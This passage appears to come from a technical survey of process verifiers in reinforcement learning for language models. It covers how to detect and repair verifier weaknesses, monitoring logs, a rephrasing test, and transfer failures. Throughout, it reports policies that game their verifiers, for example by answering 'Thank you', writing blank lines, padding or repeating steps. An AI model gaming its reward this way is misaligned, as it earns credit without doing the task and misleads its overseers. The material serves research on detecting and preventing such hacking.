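Shihab and Afrin also fine-tuned the verifier to score the successful edits lower. The share of new problems with a successful edit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest score increase fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Fine-tuning on random edits worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the archive. The repaired verifier was better at ranking but slightly less well calibrated, and nobody trained a policy on it.

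### What an archive cannot certify

In a simulated grid of 576 cells with known weaknesses, Shihab and Afrin repaired 96% of the cells, and the worst remaining weakness was still 62% as large as the original worst one. Even with 99.8% repaired, the one unrepaired cell had a weakness 15% as large as the original worst. The fraction of repaired cells limits the average remaining weakness and the number of cells that may still be bad, but not how bad the worst one can be.

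A worst-case guarantee must cover untested edits. Suppose the gain from an edit changes by at most L for each unit of distance between edits, every possible edit lies within distance r of a tested one, and no tested edit gains more than ε. Then no edit gains more than ε + Lr. For example, if ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the limit is 0.07. Real text has no established way to measure the distance or to find L and r, so the team's calculations for actual verifiers are illustrations rather than guarantees.

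Even a repaired cell is uncertain, because the search may not have found its worst edit. The grid also leaves out other kinds of behaviour. For example, none of its five kinds of edit replaces the whole solution with "Thank you", which is how policies exploited the minimum in Cheng and colleagues' runs. The minimum did well in the stress test because the test concentrated on additions. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that withstood attacks designed with access to its gradients, but a policy later exploited it in training.

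### Deciding whether to train

Examining the pairs that a reward ranks wrongly is more useful than counting them. If many of them share a feature that the policy can easily produce, the designer should change the reward and repeat the audit, even if the selection error is low. For rewards such as sufficiency and recall-only, Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term. If the misranked pairs have nothing obvious in common, a longer pilot can show whether the errors only slow learning.

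When known answers are available, the designer can also measure how often a suspicious feature appears in the starting policy's solutions, and its conditional advantage. A sample of 300 solutions has a 95% chance of including a feature that occurs in 1% of solutions, but only a 3% chance of including one that occurs in 1 in 10,000. Testing rare behaviour therefore requires written examples and edited solutions.

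The pilot adds information about the policy and the optimiser. If most groups get identical rewards, as in the outcome-only run, the designer needs a more detailed reward or problems of a different difficulty. If the reward rises while the score on an independent check stops improving, the policy may already be exploiting an error in the verifier. By about step 50, a third of the way through training, the policies in the sufficiency runs were citing more features than those in almost every other run.

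A pilot run that shows no failure is weaker evidence than one that fails. The "Thank you" failure appeared only at step 270. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which 5 of 10 runs with the same judge collapsed on MATH, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. If half of all runs fail, a single pilot has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and three independent pilots have a 12.5% chance of all missing it, provided each runs long enough for the failure to appear.

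If a designer trains on a verifier despite some doubt about it, occasional correct rewards can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used the correct checker on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

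## Recognising a policy that exploits its verifier

A verifier can pass every test before training and still fail hundreds of updates into the run. The designer can't detect this failure from the reward alone and needs to record other measurements, because the reward rises both when the policy solves more problems and when the policy exploits an error in the verifier.

### What to record during a run

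The most important measurement is task success on a fixed set of held-out problems. The policy attempts these problems about every 25 updates, and its answers are graded by an outcome check or a second judge kept out of training. The verifier should score the same solutions so that the two figures are comparable. At an accuracy of 45%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 problems and 9.1 with 30, so a single AIME competition has too few problems to track a run's progress.

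The table shows an invented log. The reward is the verifier's mean step score, KL is the distance from the starting policy, and the last column gives the share of groups in which every solution gets the same reward.

| Update | Reward | Held-out accuracy | Steps | Words | Repetition | KL per token | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 41% | 8 | 310 | 0.05 | 0 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 47% | 9 | 330 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3% |
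| 200 | 0.74 | 48% | 15 | 520 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 300 | 0.88 | 39% | 31 | 1,100 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 17% |

For the first 100 updates, reward and accuracy rise together. Over the next 100, reward rises by another 0.11, but accuracy gains only one point, which is within the noise, and solutions lengthen from 9 steps to 15. The designer should start reading solutions now, even though accuracy has not fallen yet, beginning with the highest-scoring ones that have wrong answers. By update 300, the policy is padding its solutions and solves fewer problems than it did at update 200.

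The other columns help explain a fall in accuracy but can't replace the accuracy figure. Length can move in either direction. In Zhang and colleagues' work on conditional reward modelling, the policies that repeated lines for reward also wrote much longer solutions, while Cheng and colleagues' policies shortened their answers to "Thank you". DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions also grew longer, but its accuracy improved.

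The number of steps and the number of words need separate columns. Gao and colleagues' policy wrote more and more tiny steps, while one of Cheng and colleagues' policies merged its whole solution into a single step. A word count would not show that merging.

A simple repetition score compares short sequences of words, called n-grams:

repetition = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

If a policy writes "x is a number" ten times, the text has 40 words and 37 sequences of four words, of which only four are distinct. The score is 1 − 4/37 = 0.89. Zhang and colleagues remove formulas and code before computing their score, so it would not detect a policy that repeats an equation. Cheng and colleagues found that this kind of measure also does not detect near-synonyms.

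### Distance from the starting policy

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the current policy π and the starting policy π₀ give to the current policy's solutions y:

KL = E[ log π(y) − log π₀(y) ]

A sudden jump in KL divergence often accompanies a collapse, but a low KL divergence does not rule out an exploit. Suppose the starting policy opens 1% of its solutions with a phrase that the verifier overrates, and the trained policy opens all of them with it. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log(1/0.01) = 4.6. Over a 500-token solution, that is 0.009 per token, less than half the value in the healthy part of the log above. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about spurious features that are easy to produce.

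Another option is to measure distance inside the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes the reward model's internal representations of the starting policy's answers and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ. For a new answer with representation s, the squared distance is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

In one dimension, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. A growing number of distant answers can be a sign of exploitation, but a better way of solving the problems could also produce answers far from the old ones. The method comes from work on reward models that score whole answers, so it is less certain how well it would work with step scores.

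The survey also warns that a diagnostic measure loses its value once training optimises against it. If the designer subtracts the repetition score from the reward, training can push the policy towards repetition that the score misses. Held-out accuracy should stay out of the reward for the same reason.

### When to call a run hacked

Researchers who compare many runs need a fixed rule for identifying reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a policy as reward hacking if its exploiting responses outnumber its correct ones, or if its share of correct responses falls below half the starting model's share. The second condition is met too late to serve as an alarm. In the invented log, accuracy would have to fall below 20.5%, but the run is already going wrong at 39%.

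The same study reports the share of random seeds in which reward hacking occurred, because it can appear earlier in some runs than in others.

### High reward with almost no correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tracked reward and accuracy in training runs where a process verifier supplied the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using two verifiers in separate runs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B checks each step for errors, so they used its lowest step score.

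With the Skywork verifier, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but faulty mathematics. With the Qwen verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

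The two failures have different causes. The opening sentence contains no mistake, and its high score comes from target mismatch, as in Cheng and colleagues' "Thank you" runs. The Skywork scores were wrong under the verifier's own target, because the verifier predicted a success rate above 0.8 for a policy that solved at most 4% of the problems.

A policy that has collapsed to one sentence will probably keep producing it, because every group then consists of identical solutions, which give GRPO no signal. Only a penalty for distance from the starting policy could still change the policy. The share of groups without signal would approach 100%, which could also happen in a healthy run if the problems had become too easy. A designer can distinguish the two cases by reading a few solutions or counting the distinct solutions in each group.

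The experiment is weaker evidence about how much learning the verifiers prevented. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy could hardly solve AIME problems before training, so it had little chance of improving under any reward. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no correct solution 92% of the time (0.99⁸). The verifier's scores then mostly rank wrong solutions against one another, and the policy can raise its reward only by writing wrong solutions that score better. The paper doesn't report a run with an outcome reward, which would have shown whether this policy could learn anything from these problems.

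On easier problems, policies trained on a verifier alone have improved. Before they collapsed, Cheng and colleagues' verifier-only runs did as well on competition problems as runs trained on outcome rewards. The AIME runs show that a policy can earn very high scores without solving problems, but not that the same verifiers would be useless on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

Tiwari and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that current process verifiers detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. In one of their tests, they changed the numbers in a problem but left the solution as it was, and the Qwen verifier's score fell by 0.85 on average. The solution was just as fluent as before, so the score must depend on whether the numbers match. Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to search for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. This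 attack failed on the Qwen verifier, although the policy exploited the same verifier within 100 steps.

### The rephrasing test

When a policy's reward rises but its accuracy doesn't, the designer still needs to know what the verifier is rewarding. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether it was rewarding the wording. They had the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems it had not trained on reworded without changing the mathematics. For example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" might become "Add the initial three numbers together". If the higher reward came from the reasoning, it should remain after the rewording.

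| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of this gain. The paper attributes that part to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

The part of the gain that survived rewording may not reflect better reasoning. The policy's accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%, so much of the content that earned the extra reward was probably wrong. Rewording also preserves some aspects of style, such as the number of steps, the layout and the habit of checking a result. The 43% therefore measures how much of the gain depended on phrasing, and the share that came from exploiting the verifier could be much larger.

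The estimate could also be too high, because rewording might lower the score of any solution. The designer can correct for this by rewording the starting policy's solutions as well. If R₀ and R₁ are the mean rewards before and after training, and R₀′ and R₁′ are the same solutions' rewards after rewording, the share of the gain due to phrasing is

[(R₁ − R₁′) − (R₀ − R₀′)] / (R₁ − R₀)

The paper doesn't give R₀′. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered a larger Skywork verifier's scores by 0.02 on average. If rewording the starting policy's solutions lowered the smaller verifier's scores by the same amount, the share would be (0.169 − 0.02)/0.395 = 38%. This correction would be too small to change the basic result.

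A designer who tested the verifier before training by rewording ordinary solutions would have seen a difference of 0.02 and concluded that wording hardly affects the score. The figure of 0.169 comes from a different size of verifier, so part of the gap may be due to the smaller model being less robust. Even so, the safest course is to repeat the rephrasing test on the policy's own solutions during the run.

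The same method works for other suspected features. The designer removes the feature, leaves the rest of the solution unchanged and scores the solution again. Deleting duplicate lines tests whether the reward depends on repetition, and merging short steps tests whether it depends on the number of steps. In the access-explanation task, deleting the cited features that didn't affect the decision would have exposed the policy that padded its citations.

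### Two verifiers with the same selection score

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two verifiers that looked almost identical in a selection test but behaved very differently in training. Both used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the human step labels, while the other used no labels or known answers.

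To train the unsupervised verifier, the team used the original language model to score how plausible each possible location of the first error was. They put a plus sign after every step before that location and a minus sign after the supposed error, then added the log probabilities that the model gave to these signs. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 after the four steps of the fraction problem. Placing the first error at step 3 scores log(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7) = −0.57, while having no error scores log(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2) = −3.02, so an error at step 3 is more plausible.

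The model judged several solutions in one prompt, with the earlier ones serving as examples for the later ones. This created a shortcut, because the total could become very high if every solution had the same label. The team penalised such sets of labels, then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning to choose error locations with a high total.

When picking the best of eight solutions, the unsupervised verifier averaged 60.1% accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks, and the supervised one averaged 60.0%. The team then used each verifier as the reward for training three policies on the harder MATH problems, following Cheng and colleagues' minimum method. Training ran for up to 532 updates, with three seeds per setting. The table shows the results when the verifier was the only reward.

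| Policy | Supervised verifier | Unsupervised verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Near-empty answers from about update 30 | One opening step from about update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Near-empty answers before update 50 | No sign of collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Near-empty answers after several hundred updates | No sign of collapse |

The supervised verifier's failures were easy to see in the log. Reward and KL divergence jumped while answer length dropped, and the policy produced little more than blank lines, which the verifier scored at about 0.65. Later in one run, around update 300, KL divergence fell again as the policy switched from blank lines to sentences that continued the prompt's instructions. The fall might have looked like a recovery, but the policy was still exploiting the verifier.

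With the unsupervised verifier, Qwen2.5-7B failed less severely, but its output was no more useful. When asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, the policy correctly split the problem into two equations, then stopped without solving them. The verifier gave this single step a score of 0.99. The other two policies would presumably have scored well with this kind of opening step too, but they never adopted it.

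The two completed runs with the unsupervised verifier produced better policies than outcome rewards did. Average accuracy on the three benchmarks was 47.3% against 43.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and 54.3% against 52.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller policy reached 45.8% with the supervised verifier, but only at the last checkpoint before it collapsed. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 updates, so runs that collapsed before the first checkpoint left nothing usable to evaluate. Saving checkpoints more often early in a run would preserve some of the progress made before a collapse.

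Outcome checks on 10% of the problems did not reliably help, although Cheng and colleagues had found this share sufficient in their main experiment. Every policy trained with the supervised verifier still collapsed, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one did so earlier than without the checks. The size of the rewards may explain this. Suppose an ordinary attempt scores 0.55 with the verifier and is correct half the time. Adding 1 for each correct answer on a tenth of the problems raises its average reward by only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to 0.60, which is still less than the 0.65 for a blank answer. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest changing the reward weights or checking more problems, but they tested neither.

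### Looking for the cause

The two verifiers differed in both their labels and their training method. To separate the effects of the two, Gadetsky and colleagues had the unsupervised verifier label the PRM800K solutions, then trained a third verifier on those labels with ordinary supervised training. This third verifier differed from the supervised one only in its labels. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on its scores, the blank answers disappeared, but the policy instead wrote its complete solution as one long step.

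This supports the team's conclusion that the labels mainly determine which exploit appears. However, the third verifier also led to different behaviour from the unsupervised one, whose policy wrote an opening step and stopped, so the training method may matter too. The experiment used only one policy and did not identify which property of the human labels made blank answers so rewarding.

Writing the whole solution in one step is also a less serious fault than writing nothing, because the policy can still solve problems. The example in the paper reaches the correct answer, but a monitor that tracked only the step count would have reported a collapse. The drawback is that the verifier gives the whole solution a single score, so the designer loses the step-level information that was the reason for using a process verifier.

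Neither the selection results nor a general measure of error detection would have predicted these differences. Scoring a blank answer before training would have been more informative, because researchers could have compared the 0.65 that the supervised verifier gave it with the verifier's scores for the starting policy's real attempts.

### What to do when the log looks wrong

The designer should first pause the run and return to a checkpoint from before the reward and held-out accuracy diverged. Continuing to train a collapsed policy rarely makes sense. A policy that writes only blank lines, for example, produces no good solutions for training to reinforce.

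Penalising whatever the policy has started to write in its reasoning can change the writing without changing the behaviour. After accidentally grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning in several cases, OpenAI stated in 2026 that it aims to avoid doing so, because it expects enough pressure of this kind to make the reasoning harder to monitor. For a model that reasons privately before it answers, this would mean applying the process verifier only to the steps of the answer.

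The remedy depends on the cause, and a small test can often identify it before another full run.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but held-out accuracy doesn't | The policy exploits the verifier, or the problems are too hard | Read high-scoring wrong solutions; run a short outcome-only comparison | Correct the reward's ranking errors, or choose problems the policy sometimes solves |
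| Reward rises and falls again after rewording | The verifier overrates certain phrasing | Reword solutions from before and after training | Retrain the verifier on reworded pairs of good and bad solutions |
| Step count grows much faster than accuracy | The reward pays for extra steps | Merge or delete empty steps and score again | Use a reward that doesn't grow with the number of steps |
| Solutions shrink to an opening line or nothing | The reward has no term for finishing | Score a blank answer and a lone opening sentence | Require a final answer and increase the weight of outcome checks |
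| One step contains the whole solution | The reward or baseline favours fewer steps | Split the text at fixed points and score again | Set step boundaries by a rule the policy can't control |
| Repetition rises | The verifier gives repeated lines high scores | Delete the repeats, including near-synonyms, and score again | Add repetitive solutions to the verifier's training data as bad examples |
| KL divergence jumps | The policy has collapsed, or the updates are too large | Restart from a checkpoint with a lower learning rate | Keep the lower rate if it helps; otherwise change the reward |
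| Most groups have no signal | All attempts succeed, all fail, or all are the same text | Check answers and count distinct solutions in each group | Change the difficulty, or return to an earlier checkpoint if the text is identical |

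## Rechecking the verifier when the policy or the task changes

When a verifier has helped to train one policy, the designer has a reason to rely on it again. A trusted update is one that the designer accepts without checking it against task success, because the verifier was reliable before. Such updates can mislead if the verifier was reliable on a different task, or with an earlier policy that wrote different solutions.

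### The same verifier on a new task

Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, applied one training method to two sets of questions about images, MathVista (mathematics) and MMMU (30 subjects). The policies were three Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The verifiers were two commercial Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored whole answers without seeing the correct ones.

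The policy generated four answers to each question. Lin paired the answer that the verifier scored highest with the one it scored lowest, and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the higher-scored answer in each pair more likely relative to the lower-scored one.

On MathVista, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.654 to 0.750 on the 500 training questions and from 0.650 to 0.730 on 300 held-out ones. On MMMU, Lin tried all six combinations of policy and verifier. Accuracy on the training questions rose by 3.52 points on average, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.42. The combination that had worked on MathVista gained 3.8 points on the training questions and lost 0.8 on the held-out ones.

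This failure is harder to notice than the reward hacking described earlier, because the policy did answer more of its training questions correctly. A designer who compared the reward with accuracy on those questions would have found nothing wrong. Lin calls the failure silent negative transfer.

The evidence that the gain did not transfer is stronger than the evidence that training did harm. MMMU had only 200 held-out questions, so at 50% accuracy the standard error of a single result is 3.5 points. More than half of the total loss came from one of the six combinations. Repeating the experiment on ScienceQA, another collection of questions with images, produced the same pattern, with a gain of 5.1 points on the training questions and a loss of 1.2 points on the held-out ones.

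### Fidelity and transferability

Either the verifier or the choice of training questions could cause such a failure. Lin separates the two by comparing the directions of three updates, each a list of changes to the model's parameters:

- g_V comes from the verifier's pairs on the training questions.
- g_P comes from correctly ordered pairs on the training questions.
- g_Q comes from correctly ordered pairs on the held-out questions.

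Gradient fidelity is F = cos(g_V, g_P), and gradient transferability is T = cos(g_P, g_Q). A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The designer wants cos(g_V, g_Q) to be positive, because then a small update along g_V also helps on the held-out questions.

F and T set a lower limit on this cosine. Let v, p and q be the three updates scaled to length 1. Both v and q can be split into a part along p and a part at right angles to it:

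v = F p + √(1 − F²) a

q = T p + √(1 − T²) b

Here a and b have length 1 and are at right angles to p. Multiplying the two lines gives

v · q = FT + √(1 − F²) √(1 − T²) (a · b)

The product a · b cannot be lower than −1, so

cos(g_V, g_Q) ≥ FT − √(1 − F²) √(1 − T²)

The right side is the cosine of arccos F + arccos T, so it is positive if these two angles add up to less than 90°. Lin calls the remaining angle, 90° − arccos F − arccos T, the Safe-Transfer Margin.

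On MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, which correspond to angles of 40.5° and 38.7°. The angles add up to 79.3°, which is 10.7° below 90°. The lower limit on the cosine is therefore 0.19 (0.593 − 0.407), and the measured value was 0.61.

A negative margin does not establish whether the cosine is positive or negative. For the 8-billion-parameter policy and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, which gives a margin of −49.6° and allows any cosine from −0.76 to almost 1. The measured cosine was −0.13. After Lin filtered the training pairs, the cosine was +0.22, although the margin was still negative at −30.6°.

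Computing F and T also requires correct labels. A designer who has correct labels for the held-out questions can measure cos(g_V, g_Q) directly and doesn't need the limit. F and T are more useful for finding the cause of a failure. If F is low, the verifier's preferences are the cause. If T is low, even correct preferences on these training questions would help little on the held-out questions. Sampling noise also lowers T, so the designer should compare T with the cosine between correct updates from two random halves of the training questions.

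Accuracy can fall even when the cosine is positive. In the MMMU example with filtered pairs, the cosine stayed between +0.14 and +0.22 throughout training, but held-out accuracy fell from 0.533 to 0.510. The cosine describes the effect of a very small update on the preference objective, but training makes many larger updates.

### Why a reversed preference is an opposite update

Suppose the verifier prefers a wrong answer to a correct one. For a pair with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the DPO update is

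β σ(−βΔ) [∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)]

Δ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The constant β was 0.1 in Lin's runs, and σ is the logistic function. When training starts, Δ is 0 and σ is ½ for every pair. At that point, swapping the two answers changes only the sign of the bracket, so a reversed pair produces the exact opposite of the correct update.

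Reversed pairs can have more influence later in training. If training has raised Δ to 10 for the correct order, σ is 0.27 for a correctly labelled pair and 0.73 for a reversed one, so the reversed pair's update is 2.7 times as large. DPO gives the largest updates to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to the label, which helps only if the label is right.

If all pairs had the same correct update, random reversals would shorten the average update without changing its direction, as in Plesner and colleagues' experiments with whole groups. The 4-billion-parameter policy and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reversal rate of 12% on MMMU. Random reversals at that rate would leave the average at 76% of the correct update's length, with an F of 1. The measured F was 0.29, so something other than random reversals had changed the update's direction.

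Pairs in which both answers are wrong are a likely cause. The chosen answer was correct in only 41% of this combination's training pairs. If the reversal rate refers to the same pairs, both answers were wrong in 47% of them. Training on such a pair reinforces a wrong answer, whichever one is chosen.

### Keeping the pairs whose chosen answer looks right

Lin's remedy, asymmetric acceptance gating, keeps a pair only if the verifier's score for the chosen answer is high, usually at least 0.9. A filter based on the difference between the two scores could keep a pair scored 0.50 and 0.05 but reject one scored 0.95 and 0.75. If the scores are calibrated, the chosen answer scored 0.50 is as likely to be wrong as right.

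For the 4-billion-parameter policy and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% of the chosen answers in a broader pool of MMMU pairs were correct. Keeping the 40% of pairs with the highest chosen scores raised this share to 87%, while keeping the 40% with the largest score differences lowered it to 47%. Filtering by chosen score does not require calibrated scores. If the scores rank the chosen answers by their probability of being correct, no other selection of the same size has a higher expected number of correct answers.

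Average held-out accuracy on MMMU ended 0.98 points above that of the starting policies with the filter, and 1.42 points below without it. The filtered runs beat the unfiltered ones in all six combinations, although one finished below its starting point. Part of the benefit may come from training on fewer pairs. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of pairs, training on randomly selected pairs raised accuracy by 6.5 points on MMMU and 4 on MathVista, while training on pairs selected by the filter raised it by 8.7 and 10 points.

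Training on correctly ordered pairs raised accuracy on the MMMU training questions by 6.67 points but held-out accuracy by only 0.80 points. Lin concludes that transfer is the main limit on MMMU. Results from a further experiment with the 4-billion-parameter policy and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over three seeds, give a more specific explanation.

| Training pairs | Order within pairs | Held-out accuracy |
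|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.514 |
| All | Verifier's | 0.505 |
| All | Correct | 0.512 |
| Filtered | Verifier's | 0.540 |
| Filtered | Correct | 0.548 |

Filtering the pairs raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, whichever order Lin used. Correcting the order added less than one point. Some of what the policy learned on MMMU could therefore transfer, and the correct labels gained little because of the pairs they were applied to. The filter may have removed questions that were too hard for the policy, on which a correct answer was often a lucky guess. Reinforcing lucky guesses would raise accuracy on the training questions without helping on others.

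### What carries over to step scores

Lin scored whole answers and trained on pairs, so the size of the MMMU loss is weak evidence about process verifiers. The geometry applies more widely, because any training method produces an update, and a designer can compare its direction with that of an update from correct labels. The result about reversals also holds for GRPO in groups of two, where the advantages are +1 and −1 unless the scores tie. In a larger group, one wrong score changes only part of the update. If the reward sums step scores, an error at one step also changes the return of every earlier step.

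A process verifier trained on competition mathematics would fail just as silently on physics or law, though this is a conjecture. Small specialised verifiers were probably trained on less varied data than the Gemini models, and one was already much worse calibrated on AIME than on MATH500 for most models. But a change of task need not ruin the ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues audited imperfect verifiers before training, and one that applied an outdated access policy did little harm.

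The confidence filter is riskier for steps than for answers. A high score for a whole answer suggests that it is right, but a high score for a step may only mean that it is harmless. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would keep the empty remark "Let's work carefully", which scores 0.95, and discard a useful step that scores 0.8. So a filter for steps would also need an outcome check.

### When the policy improves

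A verifier's fidelity can fall as the policy changes, even when the questions and the verifier stay the same. Lin measured fidelity during training for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the verifier. It fell from 0.38 at the start to 0.29 halfway through and 0.24 at the end. With filtered pairs, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The decline must come from the policy, because the questions and the verifier did not change. These results cover only one combination of policy and verifier on one task.

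Gupta and Joshi cite two earlier findings that verifiers become less accurate as the policy improves. The sources support narrower claims.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the fall in the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects. They had 15 models solve the same problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the known answers, but they did not train a policy. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B wrote out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting a whole solution. On mathematics, it rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

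Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weaker models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect without solving the problem. Stronger models more often miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake. The verifier and the stronger model also belong to the same family, so they may miss the same mistakes, but the pattern held for nearly all the verifiers. A policy that improves during training could also shift from contradicting itself to making consistent mistakes, though the experiment did not test this.

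Overall accuracy can hide such a decline. The table combines the two measured rejection rates with invented figures for the other inputs.

| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 40% | 80% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 68% | 17% |
| Verdicts that are right | 79% | 79% |
| J | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The verifier judges about 79% of solutions correctly in both cases, because the stronger policy writes fewer wrong ones. But J, the difference between the pass rates of correct and wrong solutions, falls by four-fifths, and the strength of the training signal falls with it. A designer should therefore measure the verifier's accuracy on wrong solutions separately.

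Replacing the verifier with a stronger one may not help much. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the models writing the solutions became stronger. For those stronger models, even GPT-4o raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 points.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) paired correct and wrong solutions by the current policy and measured how often a process verifier scored the correct one higher, which is 1 minus the selection error. A fixed verifier's accuracy started high but gradually fell over more than 200 training steps. When they kept updating the same verifier during training, its accuracy rose.

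This is more direct evidence, but it comes from one fixed verifier, trained on 500,000 solutions by other models. The test also used the verifier's total score for each solution, so it does not show whether the scores of individual steps became worse.

### Updating the verifier along with the policy

Retraining an ordinary process verifier during a run would require new step labels for every batch. Cui and colleagues avoid this with PRIME, a method that updates the verifier using only outcome checks. PRIME relies on the implicit process reward model from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024).

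An implicit verifier is a language model whose probabilities are compared with those of a fixed reference model. Each token, a word or part of a word, earns

r(token) = β log [ probability under the verifier / probability under the reference ]

The rewards across a whole solution sum to r(y). Training adjusts the verifier, without step labels, so that σ(r(y)) predicts whether the final answer is correct.

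Suppose the tokens in the four steps of the failed solution to the fraction problem have total log-ratios of +4, +3, −30 and −5. With β = 0.05, the step rewards are 0.20, 0.15, −1.50 and −0.25. Their total of −1.40 predicts a 20% chance of a correct answer. Most of the penalty falls on the third step, where the mistake is, but training does not guarantee this because it constrains only the total. The verifier has to learn from many solutions which steps tend to appear in wrong ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that such token rewards can fit the training data well but often generalise poorly, which is another reason to keep updating the verifier.

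In PRIME, the policy, the verifier and the reference all start as the same model. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and an outcome check grades them.
2. A filter removes problems on which the policy's accuracy is outside a chosen range.
3. The verifier scores every token of the remaining solutions.
4. The outcomes become new training data for the verifier.
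5. The policy is updated with an advantage that adds the return from the token rewards to the outcome reward, each measured against the other solutions to the same problem.

The fourth step works against reward hacking. If the policy learns to use a phrase that the verifier overrates, wrong solutions containing that phrase immediately enter the verifier's training data as failures, and the phrase then earns less reward. With a fixed verifier, the policy could keep getting rewarded for it.

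Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model they had fine-tuned on worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Training | Steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 28.8% |
| Outcome only | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 160 | 36.5% |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9% |

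PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, or 28% longer (the paper says 24%), so PRIME needed about half the time overall. Its benchmark lead appeared late, between steps 160 and 240, which would be weak evidence from a single run, but PRIME also stayed ahead by 3.7% in a longer, 800-step comparison.

Unexpectedly, a verifier that began as a copy of the policy, and at first gave every token a reward of zero, trained a better policy than one pretrained on 500,000 solutions. Cui and colleagues suggest that the copy did better because it learned only from the current policy's solutions. Updating the pretrained verifier during training also produced a better policy than leaving it fixed.

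### When updating fails

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) found that updating a verifier online can make it worse. With simple online updates on Llama3.2-1B, the verifier's accuracy quickly fell to about chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen verifier. Balancing the updates made them stable. On Qwen3-0.6B, a verifier with a changed training target averaged 15.4% on five mathematics benchmarks without balancing and 16.7% with it. The older implicit verifier averaged 14.7% without balancing.

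An imbalance between successes and failures could explain the conflict with Cui and colleagues' results. If a weak policy fails on nearly every problem, the verifier can fit the new labels by predicting failure everywhere, so it no longer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones. PRIME's filter removes problems that are far too hard or too easy, which also balances the verifier's data. Leaving out the filter may therefore weaken the verifier as well as slow training.

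*rePIRL* (2026) updates the verifier with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. It treats the policy's correct solutions as good examples and its failed ones as bad. This worked better than leaving the correct solutions out of the verifier's training. Like PRIME, it needs a way to check which solutions are correct.

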